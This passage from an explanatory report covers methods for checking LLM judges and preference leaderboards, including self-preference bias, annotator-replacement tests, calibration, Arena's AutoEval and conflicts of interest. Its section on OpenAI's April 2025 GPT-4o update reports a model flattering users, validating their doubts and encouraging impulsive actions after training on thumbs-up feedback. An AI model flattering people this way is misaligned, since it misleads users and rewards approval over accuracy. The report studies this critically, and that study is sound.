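Judges also tend to favour their own answers. On September 30, 2026, Arena reported a 70% excess relative to how often people chose those answers. With that excess, a judge would choose its own answers 68% of the time if people chose them 40% of the time.

Human choices are a useful baseline for measuring self-preference in automatic judges, because a model that often picks its own answers may simply write good ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that much of stronger models' self-preference reflects better answers, but that it does harm when those models are wrong.

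Hiding the models' names doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own output. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) reduced this self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when stylistic differences were removed more thoroughly. Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models are unrelated. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour related "student" models, which learn from another model's output.

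A direct way to check whether an automatic judge favours models related to it is to compare each model's win rate under the judge with its win rate among people on the same items. If the related models' win rates are 8 points higher under the judge than among people, and other models' are 2 points lower, the judge probably favours the related models, and a leaderboard based on its choices would too.

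#### Consistency and human agreement

An automatic judge can score the same answer consistently and still be wrong. Tiwari had nine people and two small open-weight judge models score 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each judge model scored every answer three times. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
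| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over human score, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores would remove the average excess, but their correlation with the human scores would remain at 0.28. Human disagreement doesn't explain the low correlations either, because the people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. That is remarkably high for nine people judging independently, so how they produced their scores is worth checking. The two judges were much smaller than the models companies now use for judging, so newer judges may do better.

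The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with people's scores. Agreement among several judges is therefore a poor substitute for human labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found, in *Rating Roulette*, that a judge's scores could vary greatly from one run to the next. Repeating each judgment is an easy way to detect this.

A judge's rate of agreement with people is easier to interpret when compared with how often people agree with each other. If 80% of people prefer the same answer on every item, two random people agree 68% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it never picks the minority answer, which it can do without understanding the answers better than people do. No judge could agree with individual people more than 80% of the time on these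 items in the long run.

#### Data for the final check

Evaluators usually try several judges and prompts, and the best result will be partly luck. They should choose the judge and its prompt using one part of the labelled data, and use the rest only once, to test that choice. All answers to the same question should stay in the same part, or the test will include questions that influenced the choice. If the judge fails and the evaluator changes its prompt, the next test needs new labels.

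### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time may be excellent if people agree with each other 63% of the time, but useless if they agree 95% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that accounts for this by checking whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three annotators and, in many cases, only 50 to 100 items.

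The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it measures how often the judge's label and the left-out annotator's label each match the remaining annotators' labels. The judge's advantage rate is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the annotator's advantage rate is defined the same way. Both rates include ties, so they can add up to more than 100%.

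Suppose that on 100 items the annotator does better on 25, the judge does better on 20, and they do equally well on 55. The annotator's rate is 80% and the judge's is 75%, a difference d of 5 points. The test allows the judge to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance, ε, at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The test statistic is:

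t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

Here n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, about 0.67 in this example. With an allowance of 20 points, t is (0.05 − 0.20)/0.067, or about −2.2, which would be significant if this were the only test. With 10 points, t is about −0.7 and the judge fails. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every annotator, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the judge if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

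Whether a judge passes therefore depends on a decision about costs. In the example, the judge did worse than the annotator and could still pass. With enough data, a judge could pass against experts while trailing them by just under 20 points. That gap may be acceptable for comparing drafts of a chatbot prompt but too large for medical answers.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some prompting method. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o matched the majority label on MT-Bench 68% of the time, about as often as experts matched each other (66%), but it didn't pass against any of the three experts. The models may have failed there partly because each item had only about two expert labels, so leaving one expert out usually left a single person to represent the group.

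#### When annotators judge different items

The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is rarely possible with a large crowd. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha) in at least 95% of the resamples.

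On MultiPref, human alpha was 0.28, so the allowance was 0.1 × (1 − 0.28), or about 0.07. Replacing one human label with a verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while using a small Gemma model's verdict lowered it to 0.14. On another dataset, about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, and even the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%) with one standard prompting method. The figure rose to 47% when counting each judge's best result from up to five methods. This is too optimistic for someone choosing a prompt, because Omar and colleagues picked the best method using the same items on which they reported the result.

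Omar and colleagues could check the test against known answers on one set of images. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less informative when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, because replacing one nearly random label with another changes little. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that.

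A judge can also pass without representing everyone. If most annotators want short answers and a minority wants detail, a judge that always follows the majority can pass. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

The tests above treat each label as the annotator's whole opinion, but an annotator may find two ratings reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing annotators to choose one rating can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge.

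Suppose annotators must say whether a joke is toxic, and 40% say yes and 60% say no. They may all be sure, or half of those who said no may think yes would also be reasonable. In the second case, 70% (40% + 0.5 × 60%) consider "toxic" a defensible label. A website that removes anything at least half of people consider reasonable to call toxic would keep the joke in the first case and delete it in the second. Both cases produce the same forced choices, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal which case is true.

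When more than one rating seems reasonable, an automatic judge may choose differently from people. For example, it might answer "toxic" in every unclear case, while people answer "not toxic". The judge and the people would then disagree often, even if both would accept exactly the same ratings as reasonable. Another judge could match people's forced choices more often while differing from them on which ratings are reasonable.

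Guerdan and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem with clearer instructions where possible. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator can offer a tie option and tell people to use it whenever either answer could reasonably be called better. Otherwise, annotators can mark every rating they consider reasonable. If an evaluator already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of label on about 100 items can show how people choose when more than one rating seems reasonable.

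In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected in the standard way performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the researchers' method. The existing datasets had only forced choices from people, so the researchers simulated which other ratings people would have accepted, assuming a range of values that they had measured in AI judges. Their argument that forced choices lose information doesn't depend on this simulation, but the estimated size of the loss does. Asking annotators for all the ratings they find acceptable would show how large the loss usually is.

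### Checking predicted probabilities

Some judges give a probability, such as an 80% chance that a person will prefer answer A. One way to check these predictions is to sort them into ranges, called reliability bins, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what people chose. In this invented example with 1,000 pairs, each prediction is the probability that a person will prefer the answer the judge favours.

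| Prediction | Pairs | Average prediction | People who chose that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 400 | 55% | 52% |
| 60–70% | 300 | 65% | 58% |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 72% |

This judge is overconfident, increasingly so as its confidence rises. The gap in the last row is too large to be chance, since the 95% interval around 72% runs from about 63% to 81%. But the judge's confidence is still informative, because people choose its favoured answer more often when that confidence is higher. An evaluator could correct the predictions by replacing 90% with 72%, and doing the same for the other rows, then check the correction on the reserved data.

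The Brier score summarises the errors in one number:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person chose the answer and 0 if not. An 80% prediction scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A judge that always predicted 50% would score 0.25. If all the predictions in each bin equal the bin's average, the judge in the table scores 0.247, barely better than 0.25. Correcting its overconfidence would lower the score to 0.239.

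Because people disagree, even an accurate judge won't get a Brier score of zero. If 60% of people prefer the same answer on every item, a judge that gives that answer a 60% chance each time will still score 0.24. Even perfect calibration doesn't make a judge useful. If model A wins 55% of comparisons, a judge that always gives A a 55% chance will pass the check with reliability bins but can't show which of A's answers are good. Evaluators should therefore report the bins together with the Brier score, and compare the score with that of a constant prediction.

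### Correcting a judge's win rate

Evaluators who can afford only a few hundred human labels can use them to correct a judge's results on thousands of other pairs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge favours model A over model B on 62% of 10,000 pairs. People also label a random 400 of these pairs. On those 400, people favour A on 55% and the judge favours A on 61%. They disagree on a quarter:

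| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B |
|---|---|---|
| People chose A | 182 | 38 |
| People chose B | 62 | 118 |

The simple correction assumes that the judge exaggerates A's share by as much on all 10,000 pairs as on the 400:

corrected share = judge's share on all pairs + (people's share − judge's share on the labelled pairs)

62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%

The simple correction removes the judge's average bias but hardly reduces the uncertainty. With the 400 human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or 2.49 points. With the correction, it is 2.48. The judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing because it disagrees with people so often that estimating the average disagreement is about as hard as estimating people's preference directly.

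The tuned version gives the judge less weight:

tuned share = people's share + λ × (judge's share on all pairs − judge's share on the labelled pairs)

The idea is that the 400 pairs may be slightly unusual. The judge favoured A a little less often on them than on the whole set, so people might also have favoured A slightly more often on the whole set. How far to adjust depends on how closely the judge's choices follow people's. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. With choices of A counted as 1 and choices of B as 0, the best value is:

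λ = covariance of people's and judge's choices / variance of judge's choices

Both chose A on 182 of the 400 pairs, or 45.5%. The covariance is 0.455 − 0.55 × 0.61, or 0.1195, and the variance is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.2379. So λ is about 0.5, and the tuned share is 55% + 0.5 × (62% − 61%), or about 55.5%. The standard error falls to 2.18 points. To express the gain in human labels, let r be the correlation between the two sets of choices (0.49 here), n the number of labelled pairs and N the total:

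equivalent human labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

400 / (1 − 0.2425 × 0.96) ≈ 520

The judge's verdicts are therefore worth about 120 extra human labels. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help much, because even an unlimited number would raise the total only from about 520 to about 528. But if the judge disagreed with people on 10% of pairs instead of 25%, with the same shares for A, the 400 labels would be worth about 1,040.

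The method requires the pairs that people label to be chosen at random. If people labelled only easy pairs, on which the judge did well, the correction would be too small for the rest. A correction for A against B can't be reused for A against C, because the judge may have a different bias towards C. The method estimates what the annotators would have preferred on the remaining pairs, so it preserves any mistakes they tend to make.

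### AutoEval

In July 2026, Arena began publishing scores for new models before people had cast enough votes. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site. According to Arena, the text version predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, partly because those judges perform poorly when neither answer is clearly better.

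To score a new model, AutoEval has it answer prompts from past battles. The reward model scores each new answer and the old answer it is compared with, and a formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people would prefer the new answer. This probability counts as a fraction of a vote. Arena then fits its usual ranking to these fractional votes and the human votes on other models. The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

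To test AutoEval on models it couldn't have seen in training, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then scored every model released later. The correlation between the automatic and live rankings was above 0.98, and most automatic scores fell within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval chose the higher-ranked model in a pair over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

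This is strong evidence that AutoEval can predict Arena's own leaderboard. A 15-point lead means winning only 52% of votes, so the system can detect small average differences. But the result doesn't show that AutoEval can judge accuracy. If voters are impressed by confident mistakes, a reward model trained on their votes will probably reward those mistakes too.

Arena describes the scores as calibrated, but its announcement includes no Brier score or reliability bins. Calibration matters here because the reward model's probabilities count as votes. If people would choose the new model 60% of the time but the reward model predicted 70%, the new model's lead would rise from about 70 points to 147. The good match with live scores suggests that such errors mostly cancel out, at least across the whole range of prompts, but they may not cancel out on a narrower set, such as legal questions.

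Voters' expectations also change, as Arena acknowledges, and new models make subtler mistakes than those in the training data. A reward model that predicted the spring 2026 rankings well could do worse a year later, so Arena needs to keep collecting human votes to retrain and check it.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A judge can rank models correctly while being wrong about many individual answers, because its random mistakes average out. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge makes the same choice as a person on 20% of items and chooses at random on the rest. The judge agrees with people on only 60% of items, but A's win rate is still 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50%, or 52%. Over 10,000 comparisons, that is four standard errors above 50%. If the judge is equally unreliable on every pair of models, it can rank them all correctly.

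The gaps between scores will still be wrong, since A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 14. The individual verdicts are also no better than before, so a developer who used this judge to choose between two answers would show users the less preferred one 40% of the time.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias towards one model. If the judge's coin came up for B 55% of the time, B would get 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 55% = 52% and finish ahead of A.

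*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested how well pairwise judging ranks models by accuracy. An AI judge compared models' answers on five benchmarks with known answers, without seeing the answer key. In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. Even so, the judge's ranking put only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. On the fifth, a set of difficult factual questions called SimpleQA, it put 20% in the wrong order. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself. When it marked each SimpleQA answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two, the share of model pairs in the wrong order rose to 38%.

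The researchers then looked at what decided the choice between two answers that were both right or both wrong. One factor was "echo", in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. In 500 pairs from a reasoning benchmark, they added repetition to one answer at a time. The judge's chance of choosing answer A fell from 65% to 29% when A had the added repetition, and rose to 81% when B did. When only one answer was correct, the effect was not distinguishable from zero, although the confidence interval allowed for a shift of up to 21 points.

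Less accurate models repeated themselves more, so the judge's bias against repetition helped it rank the models by accuracy. Rankings based only on the pairs where correctness didn't decide the better answer were still fairly close to the accuracy rankings. But a developer could stop a model from repeating itself without making it more accurate, and its rank would probably rise. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had tuned to score well with the judge.

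A high correlation can also hide errors among neighbouring models. For n models, the usual rank correlation, Spearman's, is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If each of 40 models is two places away from its correct rank, the squared rank differences add up to 40 × 2², or 160, and the Spearman correlation is still 0.985, even though the best model is in third place.

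## How developers and users rely on preference scores

People can read too much into a ranking even when it is statistically sound. Researchers could test for this by showing people two models' scores and asking how often voters would choose the first model's answer. Someone who expected a model with a 7-point Elo lead to win 70% of the time would be trusting the ranking far too much, since the correct figure is 51%. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence comes from a handful of interviews and surveys, and from a few cases in which a company has explained what went wrong.

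### What researchers say about leaderboards

The closest study, *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students. It reports that all eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but kept using them as a rough guide. Seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because the prompts come from real users. Seven wanted leaderboards to show costs, and four wanted to know who the voters were.

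It can be reasonable to use a ranking you distrust, because a rough ranking can rule out weak models without identifying the best one. The evidence that people use leaderboards is also limited. Five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed them examples. By the study's count, only three people used leaderboards to narrow their choice. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that interviews record what people say they do, and they call for studies that track which models people pick after seeing a ranking.

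Usage data are weak evidence of how much users rely on preference scores. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's share of the text that open models process on hosting platforms fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama 4 ranked second on Arena that April, which evidently didn't keep Meta's users. However, the decline doesn't show how much anyone trusted the ranking, because users couldn't get the version that had earned it and strong Chinese models were arriving at the same time.

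### Vibe-testing

Many people try a new model on their own work and see how it feels, a practice known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, and 82% said they had done it. They most often tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. They judged the answers on correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with the way they work (41%). About 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Almost all the volunteers were AI experts or other technical people, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

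The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and videos, and concluded that vibe-testers personalise both the prompts and the criteria. They then built an automated version of vibe-testing to see whether this personalisation changes which model wins. They invented four users who differed in programming skill and preferences. An AI model rewrote 100 standard programming problems to suit each user, and AI judges compared two models' answers by that user's criteria. If only one answer was correct, it won automatically.

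This table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model:

| Invented user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the same original prompts, changing only the criteria moved GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% by the beginner's standards to 91% by the advanced developer's. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code at length. When the prompts showed that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 usually won, presumably because it explained more. The results on the original prompts therefore reflected the models' default style more than their ability to help a beginner.

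The effect was smaller for some other models. Personalised prompts barely changed preferences between two Qwen models of different sizes, except for the advanced developer, who switched from the smaller model to the larger.

It is unknown whether real users would reverse their preferences in the same way. Six graduate students checked some of the AI judges' choices and agreed with them 89% of the time on the original prompts. But the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed, which probably raised that figure. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive.

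Vibe-testing lets people ask the right questions, but they usually ask too few to distinguish similar models. If two models are equally good and someone tries five prompts, one of the models will win at least four of them 37.5% of the time.

### Criteria that change during grading

People may not know their own criteria until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks for AI outputs. The developers gave each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

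Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after noticing new kinds of mistakes, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another saw that some answers listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name from a hashtag should count. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". One developer resisted it and twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

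Drift in grading criteria makes early and late grades hard to compare, even when the later criteria are better because they reflect more experience. If a developer grades all of model A's answers first and relaxes the rules before grading model B's, B will get better marks for the same work. Mixing the answers in random order prevents this, and regrading the first few at the end shows how far the standard has moved. Pairwise comparison also helps, because the grader judges both answers at once by the same standard.

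The developers had at most 40 minutes, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the developers changed their criteria in response to particular outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. If they are right, a company that checks its automatic judge against labels of an older model's outputs may be using standards its staff no longer hold.

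### What product teams do with feedback

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing AI models, in fields such as healthcare, law and car manufacturing. Twelve began with informal vibe checks and 17 collected feedback from users. Several consulted leaderboards or benchmarks when choosing a model, but none ran a full set of standard benchmarks on the finished product.

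Six doubted the value of simple signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One, who worked on legal research software, pointed out that an answer can go wrong in several ways and that a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Watching users was sometimes more informative. In one test, the model did something only roughly related to the request. The developers called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the model had done exactly what was asked.

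Seventeen of the 19 struggled to turn results into improvements. One team learned that a tester found its chatbot patronising, but couldn't tell whether to change its instructions, its tone or the length of its replies. At another company, nobody would say what score would be bad enough to withdraw the product. Preference scores leave developers with the same difficulty, because a 45% win rate shows that people like the rival's answers more, but not why. Teams can at least decide beforehand which results would delay a release, so that they don't explain away a bad score.

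### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had the opposite problem. The preference results were good, and the company acted on them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

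Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

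OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and released the model over April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The company said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both the training reward and the test. If people approve of flattery in the moment, training produces more of it and the test counts it as an improvement. This is likely, since people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. A useful check had to measure something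 other than immediate approval, such as whether the model corrects users who are wrong.

OpenAI's testers were right to doubt the update, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If such doubts are common, blocking a release over each one would stop nearly every release. A more practical rule would be to hold the release until someone has turned the doubt into a specific test and run it.

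OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Flattery gets its own tests before release.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

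### Arena's independence

OpenAI had good reason to want an accurate test of its own model, but the operator of a public leaderboard may depend on the companies it ranks. Arena has sold evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses since September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that this service had brought Arena's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to $100 million. It had been $30 million in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The October funding round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

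Arena has a reason to keep large developers happy, because a major customer that disliked its ranking could leave. Arena's pricing creates a less obvious conflict. Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. The strict limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues wanted could therefore cost Arena money if developers pay for those tests.

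None of this shows that Arena has changed a score for a customer. Singh and colleagues found unequal access rather than altered scores, but they published their audit before the paid service existed. Arena also has a strong incentive to stay honest, because developers pay to learn how people react to their models and rigged results would be worthless to them. That incentive is weaker for the public ranking, because a developer can advertise a flattering rank whether or not it is accurate.

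When it became a company in 2025, LMArena pledged to always be neutral, open and community-driven. It publishes confidence intervals and testing rules, and has released its ranking code under a licence that lets anyone use or modify it. Outsiders can use this code to recalculate scores from the votes LMArena has made public, but they can't check the votes it hasn't released, or whether it filtered the released ones fairly. One public dataset that works with the code has about 140,000 votes, 1.5% as many as the November 2026 text leaderboard is based on.

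Arena also funds independent research on evaluation, which is useful but could give some of the people best able to criticise the company a financial tie to it. An outside auditor with access to all the votes would be a stronger safeguard, and so would labelling each ranked model whose developer is an Arena customer.

### What a preference result should report

Readers can't correct for a conflict of interest, or for most other weaknesses, unless the publisher discloses the details.

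| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Who judged, and whose prompts they used | Experts, crowd workers and voters can favour different models |
| Number of people per item | One label can't distinguish a close call from a clear favourite |
| Instructions | The more helpful answer may not be the more accurate one |
| Number of ties, and how the analyst counted them | Dropping ties makes a small lead look larger |
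| Labels by annotator | A lead may come from only a few people |
| Confidence interval, and what it assumes | Repeated judgments on one item aren't independent |
| Models tested but not reported | The best of several attempts is partly lucky |
| Who paid, and who chose the prompts | A developer may choose a test that suits its model |

Some researchers already fill in checklists of this kind. The one in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers who reviewed the AI outputs, how independently they worked, how they selected the outputs, and whether the reviews led to changes in the study. According to the checklist, the first author reviewed the outputs alone, without formal annotation. Readers who know how limited this check was can give it the right weight.

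### From "A beats B" to a supportable claim

Suppose a company announces that model A, its new customer-support assistant, beats model B by 57% to 43%. Twelve of its support staff compared the two models' answers to 400 customer questions. Each person made 100 judgments, giving three judgments per question. They preferred A 480 times and B 360 times, and declared 360 ties. The company had tested five versions of A and reported only the best.

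The 57% leaves out the ties (480/840). Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives A (480 + 180)/1,200, or 55%.

The 1,200 judgments aren't independent, because people judging the same question tend to agree. If the correlation between judgments of the same question is 0.4, the 1,200 judgments carry about as much information as 1,200/(1 + 2 × 0.4), or 667, independent ones. The standard error is then 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 52% to 58%. Allowing for the five versions requires 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to 51% to 59%.

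The labels by annotator could still change the picture. A's lead is 120 judgments. If two enthusiasts chose A every time, they gave it a lead of 200, which means that the other ten people preferred B on balance. If the labels show nothing like this, the company could say:

> Twelve of our support staff compared two models' answers to 400 customer questions. They preferred model A (the best of five versions) in 40% of judgments and model B in 30%, and judged the other 30% ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate was 55% (95% interval: 51% to 59%, allowing for the choice among five versions).

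This is a reasonable basis for choosing A over B for the same support work, as long as the two cost about the same and A has passed a separate accuracy test. If A costs twice as much, the company has to decide whether such a small advantage is worth the money.

The result can't show whether A's answers are true, because nobody asked the staff to check them. It also doesn't establish that customers would agree with the staff or that A would win in another language. Even a wide lead wouldn't justify letting A give medical advice. If the company wants a firmer estimate of A's lead, it should test the chosen version again on new questions, which would also remove the need to adjust for having tested the other four versions.
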